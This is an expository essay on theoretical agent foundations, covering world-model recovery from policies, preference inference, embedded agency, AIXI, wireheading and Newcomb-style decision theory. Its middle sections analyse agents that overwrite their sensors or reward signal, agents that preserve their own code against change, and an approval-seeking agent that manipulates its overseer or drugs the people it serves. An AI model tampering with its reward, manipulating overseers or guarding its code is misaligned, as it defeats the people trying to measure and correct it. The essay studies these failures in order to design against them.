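*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the recovery theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The lamp example shows why δ needs a limit. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose a lamp and then carries out that option as well as possible. It succeeds with probability one half whatever *k* is. Since no policy succeeds with probability above 1, the robot meets the requirement for δ = 0.5 on these goals without knowing how often it falls.

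*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent do well at every goal and assumes only that its average regret is low. Regret is the fraction of the best achievable success probability that the agent gives up. The proof turns goals into bets. If an event has probability 0.8, an agent that bets against it with probability *w* has a regret of 0.75*w*, so a regret of 0.03 means that it makes the wrong bet 4% of the time. If the event has probability 0.51, the regret is only about 0.04*w*, so even an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of about 0.04. An agent with low regret must therefore usually bet correctly when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but not when the two are almost equally likely.

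When the agent can see the full state, this is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately, on average. Richens and colleagues can make the error as small as they like by using deeper goals. Because Nayebi assumes less, the limit on the error includes a term proportional to the average regret, and deeper goals don't reduce that term.

The original delivery robot could see the frost light but not the ice. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know in such cases. Nayebi proves that it must distinguish between situations that call for opposite, confident bets, even if they look the same at the moment. For example, a light that has been on every day for three weeks in July is probably stuck, while one that came on overnight in January probably means there is ice. A robot that makes the same bet in both cases will do badly in at least one, so a robot with low regret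 across such cases must remember something about earlier mornings.

An observer can't always recover the robot's probabilities from these bets. An optimal robot bets the same way whether it gives an event a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, so a simple bet shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a stated chance of winning, and varies that chance to find where the agent is indifferent, as Ramsey's method of measuring belief does with a person. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4*K*²). With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 for an agent with no regret and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 0.01.

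These requirements depend on the tasks. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

### What would happen and what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates questions about interventions, such as "If the robot takes the road, how likely is it to arrive on time?", from questions about counterfactuals, such as "The robot took the courtyard and was late, so would it have been on time by the road?"

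Transition probabilities answer questions about the effects of interventions. Nayebi shows that a policy with low average regret must contain approximate answers to these questions, as long as choosing an action amounts to intervening on the environment. But in general an observer can't recover counterfactuals, even from an agent that is optimal for every test goal.

Suppose the courtyard and the road each get the robot there on time on half of all mornings. In one town, bad weather blocks both routes on the same mornings. In another, crowds block exactly one route each morning, and either is equally likely. The robot can't see the weather or the crowds before it sets off. If it goes through the courtyard and is late, the road would also have made it late in the first town, but would have got it there on time in the second. Because the robot takes only one route each morning, both towns give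 it the same transition probabilities, and the same policies are optimal in both. To work out whether the other route would have been on time, it would need to know what blocks the routes and how the two blockages are related. In a deterministic environment, the transition probabilities are enough, because the state and the action together fix the result.

A planner can compare actions before taking one without knowing counterfactuals, because it needs only the effects of interventions. Counterfactuals matter more afterwards, for instance when someone asks whether the robot's choice of route caused the delay.

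### One policy with three explanations

In these recovery procedures, the observer knows the agent's goal because they set it. With people, and with trained systems whose goals nobody wrote down, the observer has to infer the goal too. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by finding a reward function that explains the behaviour. It usually assumes that the person acts optimally apart from random errors, although people also make systematic mistakes.

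In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about a person without assuming how rational the person is. They describe the person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy π, and looks for pairs (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

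The delivery robot's policy was to take the road when the frost light is on and the courtyard when it is off. At least three pairs produce it:

| Planner | Reward | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest expected reward | The original table | Courtyard 0, road 5: takes the road | Courtyard 8.8, road 5: takes the courtyard |
| Chooses the lowest expected reward | The original table times −1 | Courtyard 0, road −5: takes the road | Courtyard −8.8, road −5: takes the courtyard |
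| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | Takes the road | Takes the courtyard |

On the first reading, the robot wants to deliver parcels quickly and plans well. On the second, it wants to be slow or to fall, but it plans so badly that it does the opposite. On the third, it has no preferences. More observation can't help, because the observer already knows what the robot will do in every situation. Yet an assistant that wanted to help the robot would clear the ice if it accepted the first reading, and spread more if it accepted the second. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

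When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it, which is the idea behind AIXI's prior. Preferring the shortest program doesn't rule out the second reading, because negating both the planner and the reward function adds almost no length.

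It doesn't rule out the third reading either. Any planner and reward that together fit the behaviour generate the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A planner that ignores the reward needs only the policy's program and a few extra instructions, so it is always among the simplest explanations. The same is true of a planner that greedily collects a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. This reward is much like the utility function Bales used to show that any behaviour can count as maximising utility.

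Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right pair of planner and reward function for a real person is more complex than these, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right planner would have to reproduce this bias in detail, while the right reward function would leave it out. The policy alone doesn't show which actions are mistakes, and people disagree about this, sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

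This part of the argument is a conjecture. It would be false if a person's goals and biases were the most compact way to generate their behaviour, because the right pair would then be as simple as any other. Even then, simplicity would not favour the right pair over the reward-ignoring planner or the version with two minus signs. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right pair can be written as a single character.

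The observer therefore has to assume something about the reward function or the planner that can't be learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People often agree about what someone else wants and what mistakes that person is making, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

### What the observer must already know

Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal. Their own procedure uses a policy and a goal to find a world model. Armstrong and Mindermann show that inverse reinforcement learning also needs an assumption about how well the agent plans.

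The recovery procedure also needs one, which is why it requires the agent to be competent at the goals it receives. Suppose the robot with the lamps secretly wanted to fail at every goal. It would flash the left lamp when *k* was 0, choosing the option that almost never succeeds, and the observer would conclude that the robot never gets across the courtyard.

Together, the results show that an observer can recover much of an agent's world model if the agent is competent at a broad range of known goals, but can't recover its goals from behaviour alone. They don't settle Wentworth's question, because they concern the information in a policy rather than the parts that produce it. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses its world model to plan. A lookup table with the right first move for every goal would reveal the same transition probabilities.

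Looking inside the agent can give more direct evidence. Interpretability researchers train probes to read features, such as the position on a game board, from a network's activations. They then alter those activations and check whether the network acts as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues caution that it can be unclear whether a model found this way is in the network, in the probe, or partly in each.

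All of these theorems also place the agent outside its environment, with transition probabilities that stay the same whatever policy it follows.

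## What does the split assume about the line between agent and world?

The recovery theorems assume that the transition probabilities are fixed before the agent acts, and that the agent is outside the world those probabilities describe. AIXI, Savage's acts and the delivery robot's table rely on the same separation between agent and world. Demski and Garrabrant call agents modelled this way dualistic, and their example of Alexei playing a video game shows how much this separation simplifies the agent's problem.

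Alexei sees the game only through the screen and changes it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. His mind can hold the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which one he is playing, but he knows what any series of presses would produce in each. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can change it.

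Emmy, who lives inside her world, has none of these advantages, and neither does a real delivery robot:

- Its inputs and outputs aren't fixed. The robot affects the campus through its wheels, but also through its heat, its radio signals and any copy of its code that somebody else runs.
- Its mind is smaller than the world. The robot's computer is a small part of the campus, so it can't store a fully detailed model of even one possible campus.
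- It has to reason about itself. A low battery or a software update may change how it chooses tomorrow, and a good plan allows for this.
- It consists of the same stuff as everything else. Meltwater from the courtyard can get into its memory.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that these complications are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts she can alter. A world much larger than she is may also contain a copy of her, which would give her decisions a second way to affect it.

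### What arg max needs

Most formal accounts of choice come down to an instruction of this form:

$$\arg\max_{a\,\in\,\text{Actions}} f(a)$$

Here the function *f* gives each action a score, and arg max returns the action with the highest score. With the robot's original numbers, *f*(courtyard) is 6 and *f*(road) is 5. The designers supplied *f* when they wrote down the table and the probability of ice.

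Emmy isn't given *f*. She has only one world, and her next action is itself a fact about it. She will take only one action, so scoring any other means evaluating something that never happens. Alexei can try a button and watch the screen, but Emmy "is the universe poking itself", in Demski and Garrabrant's phrase, because she is part of the world she acts on.

The assumption of a line between agent and world is easy to overlook because people write decision problems from the outside. To compare two agents on a problem, we take one out and put the other in. We can do this only after dividing the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, which Demski and Garrabrant regard as most of the work of the comparison. The agent can't use this division because it can't observe how the world would respond to a different agent in its place.

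Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct hypotheticals and that agents just invent them. But they think this leaves the puzzle unsolved, because people reliably choose $10 over $5 and nobody can yet write down in general how they do it. The five-and-ten problem shows that a formal agent that reasons about its own code can get even this choice wrong.

### States that don't depend on the act

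In standard decision theory, the boundary between agent and world is implicit in a condition on the states. Savage's formula gives each state one probability and uses it to rate every act, which makes sense only if the state doesn't depend on the act.

Suppose the robot leaks cooling water, which sometimes freezes under its wheels. The probability of ice in the courtyard is 0.2 if the robot takes the road and 0.6 if it takes the courtyard. Using 0.2 for both acts still gives the courtyard an expected utility of 6, but the correct figure is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, so the robot should take the road.

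The designers can save Savage's formula by choosing different states:

| State | Probability | Courtyard | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy whatever the robot does | 0.2 | −10 | 5 |
| Icy only if the robot enters | 0.4 | −10 | 5 |
| Dry whatever the robot does | 0.4 | 10 | 5 |

The robot's choice doesn't affect which of these states is the true one, and the courtyard is now worth −2, as it should be. But to write the second row, the designers already had to know how the ice responds to each act. They have moved the function that arg max needs into the definition of the states.

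Jeffrey's conditional probabilities avoid the condition, but they don't settle which kinds of dependence should influence a choice. The leak is an ordinary physical effect. Suppose instead that the campus scheduler ran the robot's code last night and sent the gritting lorry to the route it predicted the robot would choose. The ice then also varies with the robot's choice, although nothing the robot does this morning can move the lorry. The rival decision theories differ on whether the robot should treat the two cases alike.

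### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI's equation separates the agent from the world by making the agent's actions inputs to every program. A program can describe a world in which an anvil crushes a computer, but not one in which this changes AIXI's own calculation, which takes place outside all the programs. The equation also takes a maximum at every step until the last cycle, so it assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action whatever happens to its hardware.

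Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats its policy as something that no event in the world can overwrite. *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion from this, that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI explores when it expects the information to be worth the risk, but it doesn't count the largest harm from this experiment, which is its own destruction.

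Hutter suggests having a person watch AIXI and lower its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that this leaves the false belief in place. Even if AIXI could predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory cells, it would remain confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. The training might keep AIXI away from anvils, but it would still have this mistaken confidence when it faced an unfamiliar danger.

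AIXI can represent an end to its observations, because some of its programs stop printing. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. If programs with 60% of the remaining weight print one observation next, programs with 30% print another and the rest print nothing, the total is 0.9. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the missing 0.1 is naturally AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. But a program that stops early contributes nothing to the sum of rewards, so death has a value of zero. An AIXI whose rewards are all positive will try to survive, while one whose rewards are all negative will try to die, even if the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant. This reading doesn't cover damage that leaves the agent running with worse judgement.

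*Anvil Problem* mentions another repair, which redefines how AIXI behaves after an action that it wouldn't have chosen. AIXI ordinarily accepts the record of its actions as given. The modified agent works out what it would have done and attributes any difference in its visible behaviour to the environment. If engineers first interfere with its hardware in small, harmless ways, it can learn that physical damage distorts its body's behaviour and infer that an anvil would do so permanently. It still has no hypothesis in which its choices come from its hardware, and it depends on the engineers to teach it about damage before it gets near an anvil. The argument also concerns an exact AIXI, and an approximate one might mistake its own past errors for outside interference.

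### An agent that can overwrite its sensor

An agent's sensors are also part of the world it acts on, which causes a problem for the utility function. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this with a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the rest of the environment and passes every observation through a program the agent writes. Each action therefore has two parts, an ordinary act and a program for the box. The initial program leaves the observations unchanged.

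Take an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1, and can program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and *r̄* its average reward if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr̄* + (1 − *p*), since the best possible case is that every world without a box pays the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

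$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67, and with an average of 0.9 it is about 0.91. A higher average reward only delays the outcome, because an agent that explores a world with a box can become as confident as necessary that the box is there.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, and would make the box display observations that meet the goal. The other tries to predict its observations, and would make the box produce something predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because the agent gains by eliminating hypotheses about the world and the box hides the evidence it needs to do that.

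This behaviour is called wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. A robot rewarded for each scan might scan the same parcel twice, which better reward design could prevent. But if the robot can rewrite the scanner's output, no definition of a successful delivery will help, and its designers have to ensure that it can't control the reward signal.

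Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case where the only alternative program always sets its reward to 0, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The box already guarantees the maximum reward, so only a change to the agent's program can lower the reward.

### Utility defined on the modelled world

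*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes scoring the state of the world that the agent infers from its observations. One of his examples fits the delivery robot. Every four minutes, a fair coin toss sets a gate to open or shut. Each minute, the robot guesses whether the gate will be open in the next minute, and a correct guess scores 1. The robot's sensor shows the gate's current position, and the robot has learned when the tosses happen, so it can be sure of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the fourth. Its average score is (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875.

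The robot can also make the sensor read "open" permanently. Whether this pays depends on what the utility function scores:

| A guess counts as correct if it matches | Leaves the sensor alone | Overwrites the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The gate's position in the robot's world model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

With the first utility function, the robot overwrites the sensor and guesses "open" for ever. With the second, overwriting leaves the gate where it is and stops the robot from finding out where that is. Hibbard's general formula for the utility of a history *h* of actions and observations is

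$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z)$$

where *q* is the most probable model of the environment given *h*, and each *z* is a possible history of that model's hidden states. In his examples, the agent does best when one *z* is much more probable than the others, so it has a reason to keep its sensors accurate.

Hibbard supports the design with two examples, not a general proof. He also notes that the agent can lose its reason to observe. In a deterministic world, the robot with an accurate model could predict the gate forever without looking, so it would lose nothing by overwriting the sensor. He proves that the agent won't replace its utility function with an easier one, because it would judge the replacement by its present utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, so the agent, like Alexei, is again separate from its world.

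It also matters which part of the world the utility function scores. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out that the sensor is part of the world. A utility function that scores the sensor's output is therefore a function of the world state, and an agent with it will tamper with the sensor like any reward maximiser. To rule this out, the function must ignore the state of the sensor, but designers may not be able to find the sensor in a neural network's representation of the world.

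The paper itself proposes agents that learn their utility function from rewards, but these agents can also manipulate what they learn. Suppose a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that values a loss at 1. Both value a neutral position at 0. The agent could lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent would become certain of that function and value the loss at 1.

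The proposed constraint allows an action only if two sets of beliefs predict the same rewards in every state it might produce. After the tampering, the agent's beliefs about the physical world predict a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about utility functions give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the plan. Losing without tampering has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In a small simulation, a reward maximiser always locked its sensor at the highest reading, while under most settings the constrained agent could choose only actions that left its sensor working.

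The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. Designers must give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor works, and the paper only sketches how to do so. The constraint also doesn't stop someone else from tampering with the sensor.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a design by Daniel Dewey in which the agent scores the predicted outcome of each plan with its current scoring procedure. The agent then gains nothing by hacking the procedure, because the unhacked version does the scoring. But if the procedure scores outcomes by how satisfied people are, the agent has an incentive to tamper with the people it is supposed to serve instead of its sensor. For example, it might give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

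### When the goal's terms disappear

If an agent scores the modelled world, a better model may not contain the things its goal refers to. Scoring inputs avoids this problem because the possible inputs stay the same when the agent's theories change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the problem an ontological crisis. The diamond-maximising agent faces one when it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects. De Blanc gives the same kind of example, with a target temperature instead of diamond.

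De Blanc's repair translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applies the old utility function to that distribution. To find a good translation, he also constructs one in the opposite direction and requires each model to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get close to the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations.

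He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best translation he found, the new cells correspond to the old ones as in the second row of this table. The third row gives the translated utilities for his agent, and the last row gives them for an agent that wanted to stand in the old cell 3:

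| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the right-hand end, as one would hope. The other goal is harder to translate because the old cell 3 was both third from the left and second from the right, and those are now different cells. The translation sends the agent to the second cell from the right, though nothing in the old utility function indicates that its designer would have preferred that cell.

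De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. His search also found several locally best translations, even in the corridor.

Hibbard instead proposes writing the goal as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent matches against whatever model it learns. The description can be text, pictures or recordings, so it need not mention atoms. It may still match nothing in the model, or several things, and Hibbard relies on designers knowing enough about the physical world to prevent this. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people seldom face the problem because everything people value seems to belong to high-level models, which contain tables, chairs and other people, and can survive a revolution in physics. They leave open what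 should happen to a person's values if the high-level model changes radically.

### Drawing the line explicitly

One response is to keep the boundary but define it explicitly. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* starts with four kinds of thing: environment states, observations, the agent's internal states, and actions. Four maps connect them by specifying what the agent observes, how an observation changes its internal state, what action each internal state leads to, and how the action changes the environment. A utility function can score any of the four kinds. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker scores observations, Hibbard's agent scores environment states, an agent that wants only to be happy scores its internal states, and one that wants only to twitch scores its actions.

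A utility function can also score the map from internal states to actions, which is the agent's way of deciding. An agent that picks whichever action its overseer will most approve of has a reason to manipulate the overseer. If it instead adopts the way of deciding that the overseer most approves of, open manipulation lowers the score, but the agent might still adopt a way of deciding that only looks safe. The framework assumes that changing this map doesn't change the other three maps. This assumption fails if the environment contains copies or predictions of the agent, and how to model such cases is still an open problem. Even without copies, what people ask a search engine depends on what they think it can answer, so an agent's way of answering affects the questions it receives.

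Orseau and Ring tried to remove the boundary in their work on space-time embedded intelligence. They describe several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this version captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt its value as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant object that the framework measures intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer who chooses which agent to put into the world. This places the designer outside the world instead of the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also has the environment compute the agent, but still describes what the agent can do by its inputs and outputs.

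Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI. The original uses programs to explain only what the environment sends back. Their version, joint AIXI, uses one distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations and rewards), so the same program can account for both. This weakens a guarantee about the agent's beliefs. In perhaps the simplest possible environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action, the original AIXI gives this pattern at least some fixed positive probability, however long it continues. Wyeth and Hutter prove that under joint AIXI's beliefs, the probability falls towards zero for some sequences of actions. The proof uses uncomputable sequences chosen to make this happen, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 restores the ability to learn deterministic environments, but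 probably not random ones.

The change also affects how the agent chooses. In joint AIXI, a program gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions correctly, so each action is evidence about which world the agent is in. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a kind of evidential decision theory. The original AIXI learns nothing about the world from its own choice of action, even if something in that world has already predicted the choice.

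## How should an agent choose when something has predicted or copied it?

If the campus scheduler has sent the gritting lorry wherever it predicted the delivery robot would go, then on choosing the courtyard, the robot has good reason to expect grit there. The two main decision theories disagree about whether the robot should treat this as a reason to choose the courtyard.

Philosophers usually debate this question using an example that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor with a good record examined the player. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the player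 to take both. The player knows everything about this setup except what the predictor predicted.

| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the predictor guessed. But most players who take both find the opaque box empty, while most who take only the opaque box get $1 million.

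### Conditioning on an act or intervening on it

Both theories maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities for a state *s* when rating an act *a*:

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)\qquad\qquad EU_{\text{CDT}}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid do(a))\,u(a,s)$$

Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act, as Jeffrey's formula does, so it uses the probability the agent should give to *s* on learning that it has done *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the act, written *do*(*a*), which means setting the act to *a* from outside and leaving everything the act doesn't cause unchanged.

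Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice the player makes, and that utility is proportional to money. Under EDT, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000*p*. Both boxes are worth $1,001,000(1 − *p*) + $1,000*p*, or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*. An agent following EDT therefore takes only the opaque box whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005. At *p* = 0.9, one box is worth $900,000 and two are worth $101,000.

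CDT uses the player's probability *q* that the million is already in the box. Intervening on the choice can't change *q*, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, and *p* doesn't appear in the calculation.

CDT has several versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972 that the agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *a*, *s* would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. David Lewis's version keeps ordinary probabilities but allows only states that specify how everything the agent cares about depends causally on what it does. He called these states dependency hypotheses. The robot's designers used three of them to allow for its leaking cooling water. Newcomb's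 problem has two, because the million is either there or missing and the player's choice can't change which.

EDT recommends taking one box only if the choice gives the player new evidence about what is in the opaque box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses a contestant whose predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both. The theories disagree only if the player knows nothing that makes the predictor's general accuracy irrelevant to her own case.

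### A copy in place of a predictor

The predictor doesn't have to make her prediction in advance, or even be a person. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that all the problem needs is a process that the player can't affect and whose result tends to match the player's choice. A copy of the player is the obvious candidate. Suppose two players in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. In this table, the first player's payoff comes first:

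| | Second player takes the thousand | Second player leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes the thousand | $1,000, $1,000 | $1,001,000, $0 |
| First player leaves it | $0, $1,001,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by taking the thousand whatever the other does, but both do better if both leave it than if both take it. In the twin version, the players think alike and know it. Each player's choice serves as a prediction of the other's, and the calculations are the same as before. Twins who follow EDT both leave the thousand and get $1 million each, while twins who follow CDT both take it and get $1,000 each.

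Lewis shows that the theories can disagree even when the copy is a poor one. They disagree whenever the copy's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This threshold is again 0.5005. He uses the average because the copy may be more reliable for one choice than for the other. In Neal's example, a predictor correctly predicts 20% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take two. The average is 0.55, so EDT still favours one box, although a player who takes it has an 80% chance of getting nothing.

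Even a stranger's choice can be similar enough to a player's own to matter under EDT. Suppose a player has seen 2*a* earlier players, half of whom left the thousand. In Neal's model, leaving the thousand raises her probability that the other player will leave it from 1/2 by 1/(4*a* + 2), and taking it lowers the probability by the same amount. After ten earlier players, the shift is about 4.5 percentage points. EDT recommends leaving the thousand if the shift is more than 0.05 points, which is the case until she has seen roughly a thousand players.

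Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the players are, because a player's choice doesn't affect whether they get the million. He also thought Newcomb's problem couldn't be dismissed as science fiction, because ordinary prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Two delivery robots running the same software would resemble each other much more closely than any two prisoners.

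### The smoking lesion

CDT looks better when the common cause is a disease. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a version with these numbers:

| | No cancer | Cancer | Probability of cancer given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 | 0.8 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | −10 | 0.2 |

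Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not smoking has one of 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so EDT seems to recommend not smoking. But not smoking can't remove the lesion. The agent would only miss a pleasure and avoid some bad news. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whatever the probability of cancer, and nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke.

Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic agent would already know whatever she could learn about the lesion from smoking. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, she learns this when she notices the desire, or "tickle". Suppose the probability of cancer given the desire is 0.8. It stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −7 and not smoking is worth −8, and an agent who follows EDT smokes. Statisticians say that the desire screens off the act from the disease, meaning that once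 she knows about the desire, the act gives her no further information about the disease.

Ellery Eells extended this tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. A rational player's beliefs and desires cause the choice, and the predictor detects them. If the player already knows them, the choice gives no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT favours taking both boxes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Lewis and others objected that an agent may not know its own beliefs and desires, or may not choose in accordance with them. Paul Horwich added that an agent may not know how its beliefs and desires produce its choice. Eells responded with a version in which the agent keeps learning from its own deliberation. But Simon Huttegger, who has developed this approach further, notes that EDT and causal decision theory can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent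 decides than the agent does. The delivery robot is in this position, since the scheduler has already seen the result of running its code.

The lesion could also affect how people reason. Neal imagines that everyone wants to smoke and knows the medical facts, but that people with the lesion tend to use a decision rule that leads them to smoke. The agent then has no tickle to notice, and the decision itself is the first sign of the lesion. Eells thought that a rational agent could ignore this possibility, because a lesion wouldn't change which rule rational people follow. Neal answers that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades, as one side of the long argument over Newcomb's problem has been. In this version EDT seems to forbid smoking, and Neal thinks the agent should smoke anyway.

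His argument relies on a test for the lesion. An agent following EDT would apparently pay to take the test, although she would smoke whatever the result. In Newcomb's problem, EDT can instead make an agent pay to stay ignorant. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supposes that a 95% accurate predictor threatens to show the player what is in the opaque box unless she pays 100,000. Once she sees the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. Refusing to pay is therefore a sign that the predictor expected her to take both. On EDT, refusing is worth only 51,000, while paying and then taking one box is worth 850,000.

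Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, replies that agents face different problems before and after they get the information, because their acts are evidence about the state only beforehand. So an agent need not be irrational to favour one act now while knowing it would favour another after looking. Ahmed's position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the idea that free information can't make an agent's prospects worse.

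### When CDT can't settle on an answer

In a story that Gibbard and Harper discuss, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death is already waiting in the city where it predicted he would be. Suppose Death's predictions are 90% accurate, surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth 0. If the man is about to leave for Aleppo, he should be 90% confident that Death is there. Under CDT, Aleppo is then worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, so he should stay. But once he is about to stay, the values swap and he should leave. EDT avoids this reversal because it values both cities at 0.1 whatever he is about to do, but it gives him no reason to prefer either.

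Richard Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability describes what has gone wrong. An option is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility according to the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Jeffrey introduced the idea to make EDT recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem. With a 90% accurate predictor, a player who has decided on one box gives the million a probability of 0.9. With that probability held fixed, one box is worth $900,000 and two are worth $901,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. A player who has decided on two boxes gives the million a probability of 0.1, and two boxes are still worth $1,000 more than one, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

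Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus. But if he can toss a coin that Death can't predict, he has an even chance of meeting Death whichever city he goes to. Tossing the coin and going straight to either city are then both worth 0.5, so the coin toss is ratifiable.

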